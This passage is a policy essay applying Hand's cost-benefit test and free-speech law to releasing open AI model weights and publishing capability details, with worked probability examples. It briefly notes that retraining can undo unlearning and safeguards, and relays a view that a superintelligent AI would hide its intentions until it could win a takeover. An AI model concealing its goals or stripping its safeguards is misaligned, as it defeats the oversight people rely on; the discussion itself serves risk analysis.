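Even a perfect test on the day of release would go out of date, because people who have the weights can connect the model to new tools, train it on new data or combine it with other models. Tse and colleagues note that retraining a model on ordinary, widely used data can weaken its safeguards by accident. They also say that "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, often only hides it. Researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. And if a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, someone can still give the model that material to read.

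Forecasts of ability have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the later one. If a developer had used the November figure to predict what rivals and defenders would have by the next autumn, the revised estimate would have shown within three months that the prediction was too low by a factor of about two.

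An estimate of a model's ability becomes too low as people add to the model after release, because they discover new uses for it without losing the old ones. The effect on P is less certain over a longer period. If newer open models overtake the published one, attackers will switch to them, and the old model will add little to P however much people have improved it.

An analyst can allow for later improvements by looking at how much previous models improved in the months after their release, and should date every estimate. Once a model is public, a new estimate is useful only for warning defenders and improving the next decision.

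### Mistakes in the analysis itself

A calculation of a very small risk may simply be wrong. Ord and colleagues point out that an expert who reports a one-in-a-million chance of disaster has really given the chance of disaster *if the analysis is sound*. The full probability has another part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Take an estimate of one in a million from an analysis that has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, suppose that the risk is one in a thousand. These illustrative figures give

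0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. Around ten-elevenths of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original estimate would be almost pointless. The analyst would do better to look for the mistake.

A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if those in all journals received as much scrutiny as those in the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The National Research Council found that mathematical and statistical errors had corrupted the results of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. In 1954 American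 physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Physicists made a subtler mistake about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator near New York. They argued that it couldn't destroy the Earth because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without doing so. But nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

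*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an estimate made with even more confidence. A physicist working on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence, even though the physics may well support the number.

This kind of error usually means that tiny estimates are too low, because almost any other figure would be higher. It barely affects larger estimates; with the same chance of a flaw, 5 per cent becomes 4.95 per cent. For model releases, P is the difference a release makes, which can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers. Discovering a flaw could therefore lower P as well as raise it, although an increase seems more likely for biological weapons, where defences are slow.

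The weak point in the formula is the risk if the analysis is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. Someone who put it at 10 per cent instead of one in a thousand would get a total risk of about one in a thousand, and could use that to oppose nearly anything. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. A model that can guide laboratory work has a plausible way of causing harm, but its critics should still have to explain why the risk would be as high as they say.

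A second, independent analysis greatly reduces the risk of error. If each analysis has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand, and the total in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. But two teams that use the same tests and imagine the same attacker aren't independent, and may well make the same mistake.

### Estimators with something to gain

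People tend to find the answer they want, even without lying. Ord and colleagues note that this bias can work in either direction, since an advocate of a project hopes to find it safe and a protester hopes to find it dangerous.

Small changes to the factors can change the estimate a lot because the factors are multiplied together. In the illustrative chain for a biological attack, five factors gave a P of 0.2 per cent a year. A developer that lowers each factor by a fifth will get 0.07 per cent, and an official who raises each by a fifth will get 0.5 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, although each value they chose looks reasonable.

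A developer that wants to publish will tend to underestimate P. A company that sells access to closed models has a reason to exaggerate the danger of a rival's open ones. Officials can expect blame for an attack but rarely for a useful model that came out late, which would push their estimates up. Masur thinks courts overestimate such dangers too. But a government that wants its country's open models to beat China's may prefer a low estimate. An analyst therefore needs to know who made an estimate, and what they wanted, before correcting it.

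Ord and colleagues recommend having a blue team try to assess the risk objectively and a red team try to demonstrate a danger. The teams then criticise each other repeatedly. This would work best if the developer didn't choose or pay the red team, and if a third group tried just as hard to show what the public would lose from a restriction. Statements against the speaker's interest should also get more weight, such as a developer's admission that it couldn't rule out a danger in a model it wanted to sell.

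### Ten releases and ten developers

A good estimate for one release can still mislead someone who is responsible for many. If ten releases each add an independent 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

After a hundred releases it would be about 9.5 per cent. This is the compounding that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

Adding up the risks doesn't by itself change the result of Hand's test. If the benefits of each release exceed its expected harm, the benefits of all ten exceed their combined expected harm too. The mistake is to round each 0.1 per cent down to zero, which is the weakness in probability thresholds that Schauer's argument exposed. The releases may also not be independent. Ten nearly identical models add much less than 1 per cent, because an attacker who has one gains little from the other nine, but ten models that each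 supply a different missing skill could add more. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically check whether the overall trend should change their threshold for release.

When several developers decide separately, an additional problem arises, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that ten developers are able to do it. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is

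1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

and one is enough, because the other nine can't recall the weights. (The figures are illustrative.) This happens even if all ten care only about the public good and their estimates are right on average. The developer that publishes is usually the one with the most favourable estimate, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize. The value of P behind an actual release is therefore likely to be too low.

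A developer can correct for this by asking what it would conclude if everyone else in its position had decided against publishing. In a simple model, Bostrom and colleagues found that even four independent decision-makers should each demand far stronger evidence of benefit than one acting alone. Developers could also share their test results, take a vote or accept the decision of a common institution. Biologists did something similar in 1974 by pausing research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules. A national regulator would solve only part of the problem, because the most permissive country would then decide for everyone.

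The 40 per cent figure assumes that the developers err independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together. The chance of a bad release would then be only 5 per cent, but their agreement would be much less reassuring.

The unilateralist's curse can also block good releases. If ten officials each had to approve a beneficial model, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the model would have about a 40 per cent chance of being blocked. A law that gives many agencies a veto will therefore tend to be too strict, even if every agency is fair.

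Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their peers, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse did some good. Their reply is reasonable for science before the Enlightenment, but companies that compete by publishing weights don't seem to need more encouragement to act alone.

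### Warnings that were too high

Most of the errors above make P too low, but analysts should not always raise it, because people have also exaggerated the danger from AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by current standards, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published smaller versions first and the full weights in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but right about the kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that people now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail.

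Later predictions have also been too high. Forecasters expected about five times as many novices to finish the 2025 laboratory trial with AI's help as actually did, and researchers found that cybercriminals were getting little benefit from AI. Such errors often come from considering the technology but not the people who would use it. In 2006, the head of the National Counterproliferation Center warned that a focus on technology alone can lead to "nightmare scenarios" with no basis in what real adversaries want and can do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes this warning in its discussion of the US government's bioterrorism assessments.

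Overestimating an enemy can create a danger. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make a powerful bomb, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared Germany was already building one, and this helped start Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

Some warnings have come true. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that people who make child sexual abuse images prefer open models because these run offline, where nobody can moderate them. According to Bengio and colleagues, reports of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks became more frequent and detailed during 2025.

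In the few cases that anyone can check, people seem to have overestimated how much attackers would achieve with AI and underestimated how fast the models would improve. If that pattern holds, an analyst should be sceptical of high estimates of how well attackers will carry out the human steps in an attack, and of low estimates of what the model can do. The pattern may not hold as models take over more of the human steps. Some warnings also can't be checked. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no attack follows, nobody will know whether the safeguards worked or there was never any danger.

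### Moving the estimate or widening the range

| Source of error | Likely effect on the estimate of P | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|
| Too few disasters to count | Wider range, in no particular direction | Compare predictions with smaller, commoner harms |
| Treating attackers' choices as random | Could be too low or too high, although total risk is too low | Compare the attacker's best option with and without the release |
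| Tests that stop too early | Too low, especially for cyberattacks | Larger budgets, and tests on modified weights |
| Improvements after release | Too low at first, less clear once newer models appear | Allow for past gains, and repeat the estimate |
| Mistakes in the analysis | Usually too low if the estimate is tiny, otherwise little change | A second analysis with different methods |
| Estimators with an interest | Depends on what the estimator wants | Opposing teams that the developer doesn't control |
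| Many developers deciding separately | Too low for the models that come out | Shared results and joint decisions |
| Attention to technology alone | Too high | Evidence about real attackers, and scored forecasts |

An analyst who adjusts for each of these separately can easily overcorrect. Doubling each of five factors to be safe makes P 32 times as large. It is better to use the most realistic figure for each factor, adjust the product once for any error with a known direction, and publish the estimate before and after the adjustment.

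## Deciding when the probability is known only as a range

Even a wide range for the added probability (P) can be enough to decide whether to release a model. If the break-even probability lies outside the range, everyone who accepts the range should reach the same decision. If it lies inside, Hand's test can't settle the decision, and whoever decides needs another rule.

### One release and two restrictions

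Suppose that a developer is about to publish a model's weights, and that the feared harm is a $10 trillion attack. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) At the $14.2 million per life that the US Department of Transportation uses, that is about 700,000 deaths. The government could delay the release for six months, at a burden of $2 billion, or ban it permanently, at a burden of $100 billion. The break-even probabilities are

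delay: $2 billion / $10 trillion = 0.02 per cent

ban: $100 billion / $10 trillion = 1 per cent

Suppose also that a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model in six months. After that, withholding the first model protects nobody, so the ban and the delay avert the same harm, which is whatever attackers would have done with the model in the meantime. (For the ban to cost so much more than the delay, it must also forbid law-abiding users to switch to the foreign model. Attackers would ignore that part.)

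Analysts put P for those six months between 0.005 and 0.5 per cent. That is a hundredfold range, but it is narrower than the spread among the forecasters who estimated the chance of a deadly disease outbreak. The expected harm runs from

0.005% × $10 trillion = $0.5 billion

to

0.5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion

The ban fails the test throughout the range, because its burden is $100 billion and the expected loss is at most $50 billion. It can therefore be rejected without a better estimate of P. The delay is undecided, because its $2 billion burden falls between the lowest and highest expected losses.

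Now suppose that the attack would do $100 trillion of harm, and nothing else changes.

| Gravity (L) | Expected harm (P × L) | Six-month delay ($2 billion) | Permanent ban ($100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $0.5 billion to $50 billion | Undecided | Fails throughout |
| $100 trillion | $5 billion to $500 billion | Passes throughout | Undecided |

The delay now passes the test at every value of P in the range, although nobody has learned anything about the probability. Two people who accept the same range may therefore disagree about the delay only because one imagines 700,000 deaths and the other 7 million, and arguing about P would not settle their disagreement.

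The ban no longer clearly fails Hand's test when compared with doing nothing, but the result is undecided. The test allows no more restriction than is needed, and the delay averts the same harm for $98 billion less. The ban becomes a serious option only if the government can't impose a delay or if no equivalent model is coming. If none appeared for five years and the monthly risk stayed the same, the ban would avert ten times as much harm as the delay. The expected harm would then range from $5 billion to $500 billion even for the smaller attack, so a mistake about when an equivalent model will appear can matter as much as a tenfold mistake about gravity.

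Ordinary precautions often divide in the same way. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, considers a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. He thinks warning systems and public education would probably cost less than the expected losses from tsunamis, but that moving everyone away from the coast would usually cost more.

### Working backwards from a decision

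In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner proposed a method for people who can't agree on a probability. *Inverse cost-benefit analysis* starts with what a society spends each year to prevent a disaster and calculates how likely the disaster would have to be to justify that amount:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending / loss if the disaster happens

This is the break-even probability with actual spending in place of B. If the result is far below the best available estimate, the society is probably spending too little.

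Reason, an American magazine, reported a talk in which Posner applied the method to a plague that terrorists release and that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the loss at $1 quadrillion, made up of $7 million for each life and another $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack, so

$2 billion / $1 quadrillion = 1 in 500,000

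Posner asserted that the true probability was much higher, but didn't say how much.

The method works well when there is a good independent estimate to compare with the result. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, goes through his figures for asteroids. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. Spending of $4 million a year implies a probability of about 1 in 750 million, while the estimated probability is about 1 in 250,000, which is a strong argument for spending more. A model release is less like the asteroid than like the Brookhaven particle collider, for which one team's upper limits on the probability of disaster ran from 1 in 50,000 a year to 1 in 500 billion. Comparing an implied probability with a range that wide doesn't show whether to spend more.

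Parson also objects that Posner's ratio leaves out how much the spending reduces the risk. If spending 1 per cent more lowers the probability by *a* per cent, the best amount to spend is

a × P × L

If *a* is 0.1, society should spend only a tenth of the expected harm. It should spend nothing on a risk that no precaution can reduce, however severe the disaster. The same correction applies to delaying a release. If thieves might steal the weights during the delay, or the rival might publish early, the delay might avert only a quarter of the added risk. The break-even probability for the $10 trillion attack would then rise from 0.02 to 0.08 per cent.

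Inverse cost-benefit analysis can show which values of P would justify a decision, but not the true value. A developer that publishes at once to avoid the $2 billion delay is acting as if P were below 0.02 per cent, or as if it didn't care about harm to strangers. Directors who refuse to estimate P can still say whether they believe it is that low.

### Settling on one number

When the break-even probability falls inside the range, the most obvious solution is to use the best single estimate of P. Governments already handle ordinary risks this way, and if the estimates are sound, it should produce the best average result over many decisions. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes. It argues that even people who care mainly about the distant future should accept this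 method in politics, because it would greatly improve on current policy.

For Hand's test, the best estimate of P is an average that gives more weight to the more believable values. This average can differ greatly from the most likely value or the middle one. Suppose P lies between 0.005 and 0.5 per cent. The point halfway between those limits is about 0.25 per cent. But an analyst might think P is as likely to be below 0.05 per cent as above it, which makes 0.05 per cent the middle value. If the analyst also thinks P is equally likely to fall within any doubling in the range, such as 0.01 to 0.02 per cent or 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the average is about 0.11 per cent.

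For the $10 trillion attack, the expected harm is about $25 billion, $5 billion or $11 billion under the three figures, and the test favours the delay in every case. For the ban and the $100 trillion attack, the expected harm is about $250 billion, $50 billion or $107 billion, against a burden of $100 billion. The average is the right figure to use, and it favours the ban by $7 billion, but nobody could defend an estimate of P precise enough to rely on that margin.

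Parson finds the same weakness in Posner's analysis of the collider. Posner calculated a net benefit of $400 million before counting the risk of disaster, then subtracted $500 million for that risk, so the project failed the cost-benefit test. Using another team's upper limit on the probability would have cut the $500 million to $10 million, and the project would have passed. Parson expects people to construct such numbers mostly to justify a choice they have already made. Posner may have had doubts himself by 2005. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) quotes an online chat in which he asked how anyone could know that a car was more likely to kill them than a terrorist, and accuses him of abandoning the cost-benefit methods that made him famous.

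### Ignoring small probabilities

A probability threshold avoids arguments about averages. If a court ignores any danger less likely than 1 per cent, the developer can publish immediately, because the whole range is below that threshold. Masur's worry about exaggerated estimates is most relevant when a government supplied the range.

But a threshold for P ignores gravity, and it helps only if it lies outside the range. If the court set it at 0.1 per cent, which is inside the range, it would have to decide whether P was above or below that figure, which is as hard as the original question.

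In his book, Posner uses a milder threshold, cutting the value of a life about a hundredfold when the risk of death is below one in a million. At $50,000 a life, and with each death counted twice to allow for future people, the extinction of 6 billion people comes to $600 trillion. The two-kilometre asteroid is more likely than one in a million, so its 1.5 billion deaths count at full value and come to $3 quadrillion. By this method, killing a quarter of humanity is five times as bad as killing everyone. Parson finds all three of Posner's reasons for the cut unpersuasive.

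### Guarding against the worst

The opposite approach is to assume the worst, in the spirit of the precautionary principle. Sunstein describes the principle as a way of recognising the limits of existing knowledge, which suits a new technology whose dangers might become clear too late to act.

"The worst" can mean either the highest plausible probability or the disaster itself, and the two readings can lead to different decisions. A regulator that uses 0.5 per cent, the top of the range, would impose the delay at either gravity. It would still reject the ban for the $10 trillion attack, because the expected loss of $50 billion is less than the ban's cost of $100 billion. But a regulator that assumes the attack will happen would ban the model even if P were one in a billion, because it would compare the full $10 trillion with $100 billion.

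The economist William Nordhaus made a similar objection to fellow economist Martin Weitzman, who had argued that a small chance of extreme climate change could overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Bet On It's *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* reports Nordhaus's reply that, by Weitzman's reasoning, the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Hand's test would justify that price only if the strike did $10²⁴ of harm, roughly ten billion years of world output.

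Society can't afford to treat every danger this way. The American Economic Association summarises research arguing that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together instead of one at a time. If a country spent 5 per cent of its income on guarding against each of twenty disasters, it would have nothing left. Withholding a model also has a worst case, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop.

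Using the top of the range is easier to defend because it keeps some connection between the restriction and the evidence. But it also gives anyone who wants a restriction a reason to push the top up, and one alarming but badly supported estimate could be enough to raise it.

### Who has to prove the danger

Hand's formula has no rule about who must prove the three quantities, and in undecided cases the result depends on who bears that burden. For the delay and the $10 trillion attack, the break-even probability is 0.02 per cent, and the evidence allows any P from 0.005 to 0.5 per cent. If the government must prove that P is above break-even, it fails and the developer may publish. If the developer must prove that P is below break-even, the developer fails and has to wait. The burden of proof would also decide the ban if the attack would do $100 trillion of harm, but it makes no difference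 when the whole range falls on one side of the break-even probability.

The result also depends on the standard of proof. The analyst who thinks each doubling of P equally likely would see about a 70 per cent chance that P is above 0.02 per cent. The government would get its delay if it only had to show that this was more likely than not, but not if it had to show near certainty, as some justices required in the Pentagon Papers case. The same analyst would see only a 35 per cent chance that P is above 0.1 per cent, the ban's break-even probability for the $100 trillion attack, so the government would lose that case under either standard.

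American courts put the burden of proof on the government in free-speech cases and on the injured person in negligence suits, so doubt usually helps whoever wants to publish. This stops officials from suppressing a model on a guess. But a very rare harm might be impossible to prove until it happens. The companies that signed Nvidia's letter and asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms would accept that risk.

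The main reason to put the burden on the developer is that it knows the model best, can pay for tests and gains from publishing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him saying that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if they "do not meet high standards of safety." A release of open weights can be blocked but not reversed. But no developer can prove that a model is safe, so a regulator that required proof would approve nothing.

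Amodei later added that the government should follow a defined process when it blocks a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that contested judgement calls are almost impossible to avoid given the state of risk assessment. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own products.

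The burden of proof could shift from the developer to the government. A law could require the developer to justify publishing before a short testing period ends, and require the government to justify extending that period. Uncertainty about the probability would then be enough to justify a short delay that does little harm, but not a ban.

### Choosing what can be undone

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer that is unsure can choose the option it can reverse. Waiting is worth more if the developer will learn something in the meantime. Suppose, for the $10 trillion attack, that P is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.5 per cent, and that a month of testing would show which. Assume also that the burden and the risk accumulate evenly over the six months. The choices then have these average losses:

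publish at once: $25 billion

wait six months: $2 billion

test for a month, then decide: $1.4 billion

The month of testing costs about $0.33 billion. If P is low, the developer then publishes and accepts $0.42 billion of remaining expected harm, for a total of $0.75 billion. If P is high, the developer waits the full six months, at a total cost of $2 billion. The average of the two totals is about $1.4 billion. If the tests couldn't distinguish the two values of P, the third option would lose its advantage.

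Anthropic made a reversible choice of this kind in the autumn of 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued. Customers kept the models they already had, and Anthropic could end the pause whenever it chose.

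The company separately postponed training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the probability. Their ability to change it is a better argument for delay than the worked example offers, since the example treats P as something developers can only measure. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

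Outsiders can't easily judge how much harm these delays cause or prevent. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected a ruinous loss. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and don't measure what customers lose by waiting. Lifland reports a model in which the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is a little higher. His estimate doesn't cover the pause on releases, which could prevent more misuse if the classifiers were as weak as Amodei suggested.

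A developer of open-weight models can't adopt Anthropic's condition for ending the pause, because people can run the weights without the classifiers. The developer would have to wait for a protection that still works after the weights are published, such as tamper-resistant filtering of training data, or repairs to the software flaws that the model can find.

The other problem is that a temporary delay can become permanent. Each six-month extension costs only $2 billion, but after 25 years the extensions would cost as much as the ban. Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough. A developer can make a delay more credible by announcing in advance what would end it and letting an outsider check. Anthropic could do this fairly easily because, according to Johnson, it has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

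### Waiting for a first harm

The blogger Scott Alexander would let some harms happen before asking for restrictions. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argued that the public resents preparing for disasters but readily reacts to them, and gave 9/11, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in as examples. People who campaign for early restrictions therefore use up a lot of goodwill and probably lose. Alexander thinks they should campaign early only when waiting for the first sign of disaster would be too late.

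He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. He doesn't think criminal hacking meets it. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with an open model, but he expects the government to ban open weights long before the internet collapses.

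He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects that an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to cause a ban. He acknowledges that the best counterargument is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt between those two stages. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent too, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

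The disagreement depends on how many attempts to expect. Suppose a year passes between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. If serious attempts happen once every five years on average, the chance of a year with no warning is

e^(−0.2) ≈ 82 per cent

If AI raises the rate to two a year, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. These figures are illustrative. Alexander's plan is reasonable at the higher rate but reckless at the lower one, and there is very little evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

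The evidence on whether a first harm leads to action is mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was quick, but it was voluntary and temporary. Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by early December.

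Alexander's argument is mainly advice to campaigners with limited political influence. A developer needs no political influence to delay its own release, so the argument gives it little reason to publish something it thinks is dangerous. In the worked example, waiting for a first harm would mean publishing at once and learning the true danger from a $10 trillion attack, unless a smaller one came first. Even if a smaller attack did come first, a ban would stop only later releases.

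## Applying the test to papers, evaluation results and attack methods

Readers can still learn something important from a paper that omits half of its methods, whereas half of a model's weights are useless. Someone deciding which capability details to publish therefore has more options than a developer deciding whether to release weights, and can sometimes avoid most of the danger while keeping most of the value.

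### How details differ from weights

Papers, test reports and descriptions of attacks are plainly speech, because people write them for other people to read. A government that wants to ban them can't argue, as it can about weights, that they express nothing. Their status as speech adds to the burden (B), since a ban deprives readers of facts and arguments, and a court will want much better proof of the added probability (P). It doesn't change P itself or the gravity of the harm (L).

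P is usually lower than for weights, because readers still have to do the work themselves. A paper about a virus might spare a group some failed experiments, but the group would still need a laboratory, materials and skilled people. This difference is shrinking for work done on a computer, because someone can now give a paper to an AI agent and tell it to carry out the steps. The danger of publishing an attack method therefore depends partly on which models are public, and can grow after publication.

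Defenders also need many of these details. A software company can't repair a flaw it hasn't heard of. Publishing the flaw can make an attack less likely or less damaging, as long as the company can act faster than the attackers.

Finally, an author can leave out a passage, which makes it harder to show that a complete ban is necessary. If cutting two pages would prevent nearly all of the harm, Hand's test doesn't justify suppressing the other thirty.

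### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge in Milwaukee granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the secret parts.

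Warren reasoned much as Hand had, though he didn't cite *Dennis*. He thought that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He called this difference the "disparity of risk." He also thought the burden was small, because the government wanted to delete only technical passages and he saw no plausible reason the public needed them to debate nuclear policy.

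His finding on probability was much more modest. He thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-size country avoid unworkable approaches and build one sooner.

He also didn't find that an attack was imminent, or even that any country was about to build a hydrogen bomb. He found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage," but by damage he meant that some countries would be able to build the weapon sooner. In his conclusions, the word "imminently" describes only the magazine's plan to publish. He believed he had met the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, which is a generous reading of that standard.

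Warren compared the gravity of annihilation with the probability of a faster weapons programme, which is the mistake that Vinson's opinion in *Dennis* invites. A better calculation would start with the time saved. Suppose that a country has ten approaches to try, that only one works, and that each takes six months. Trying them in random order would take 33 months on average, so an article that identified the right one would save 27 months. Suppose also that each extra year with the bomb adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a war that kills 10 million people, a loss of $142 trillion at $14.2 million a life. The article would then add

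2.25 years × 1/10,000 × $142 trillion ≈ $32 billion

of expected harm, which is far more than the value of a few technical passages. But if the country's scientists could have found the same approach after a week in a library, the article would save a week and add about $270 million. If the country needed five years to build its factories anyway, and could do the research in the meantime, the article would add nothing. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

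So the case depended on how much time the article would save, and the experts disagreed about that. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the concepts weren't in the public literature and that he didn't believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own account, quotes other experts who thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work them out from public documents. Warren considered appointing such a panel but decided it would only produce more opinions. He pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. That could be because the secret was hard to find, or only because few countries had the industry to build one.

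The secrecy order made his estimate harder to check. In a recording from MPR (1979), the magazine's editor describes how a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter spent a week in public libraries and then published an article about thermonuclear weapons. That was good evidence that Morland's article would add little, but the order barred the editor from telling anyone whether the reporter's article was accurate.

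The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. By then newspapers had published the information, so the government gave up and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The lawsuit may have helped other countries a little by confirming that Morland was on the right track. A visible redaction in an AI paper could give readers similar confirmation.

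### Instructions for a murder

Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill his ex-wife and their eight-year-old son so that Horn would receive the boy's $2 million settlement for the injuries that paralysed him. Perry killed them and a nurse, having prepared with *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers published by Paladin. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders. For the purposes of the case, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to train professional murderers, but argued that the First Amendment still protected it (OUP's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*).

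The trial judge agreed with Paladin, but the appeals court reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). According to MTSU's *Hit Man Manual*, the appeals court read *Brandenburg* as protecting abstract teaching of violence but not preparation for it. The imminence requirement was not a real obstacle, even though Perry had ordered the book about a year before the murders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (European Audiovisual Observatory). Paladin's insurer then decided not to risk a jury trial, and Paladin withdrew the book (IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*).

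The ruling offers little guidance on ordinary research, because the court relied heavily on Paladin's purpose, and a laboratory that publishes an evaluation of a model's hacking skills doesn't want anyone to be hacked. In Hand's test, purpose matters only as a clue to who the readers are. A burglar learns the same thing from a manual for burglars as from an identical manual for locksmiths, but far more of the second manual's readers are honest, so banning it would prevent much more legitimate use.

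In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh objected to making the result depend on the speaker's purpose. Much of the speech that helps criminals, such as chemistry books, news stories and reports on weak computer security, also helps other people. Volokh thought juries would often have to guess at an author's motives, and that honest authors would keep quiet for fear of a wrong guess. He would generally protect such speech, but would let governments restrict it when the speaker gives it to a few people he knows are likely to use it to commit a crime, when it has almost no lawful use (a stolen password, for example), or when it could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

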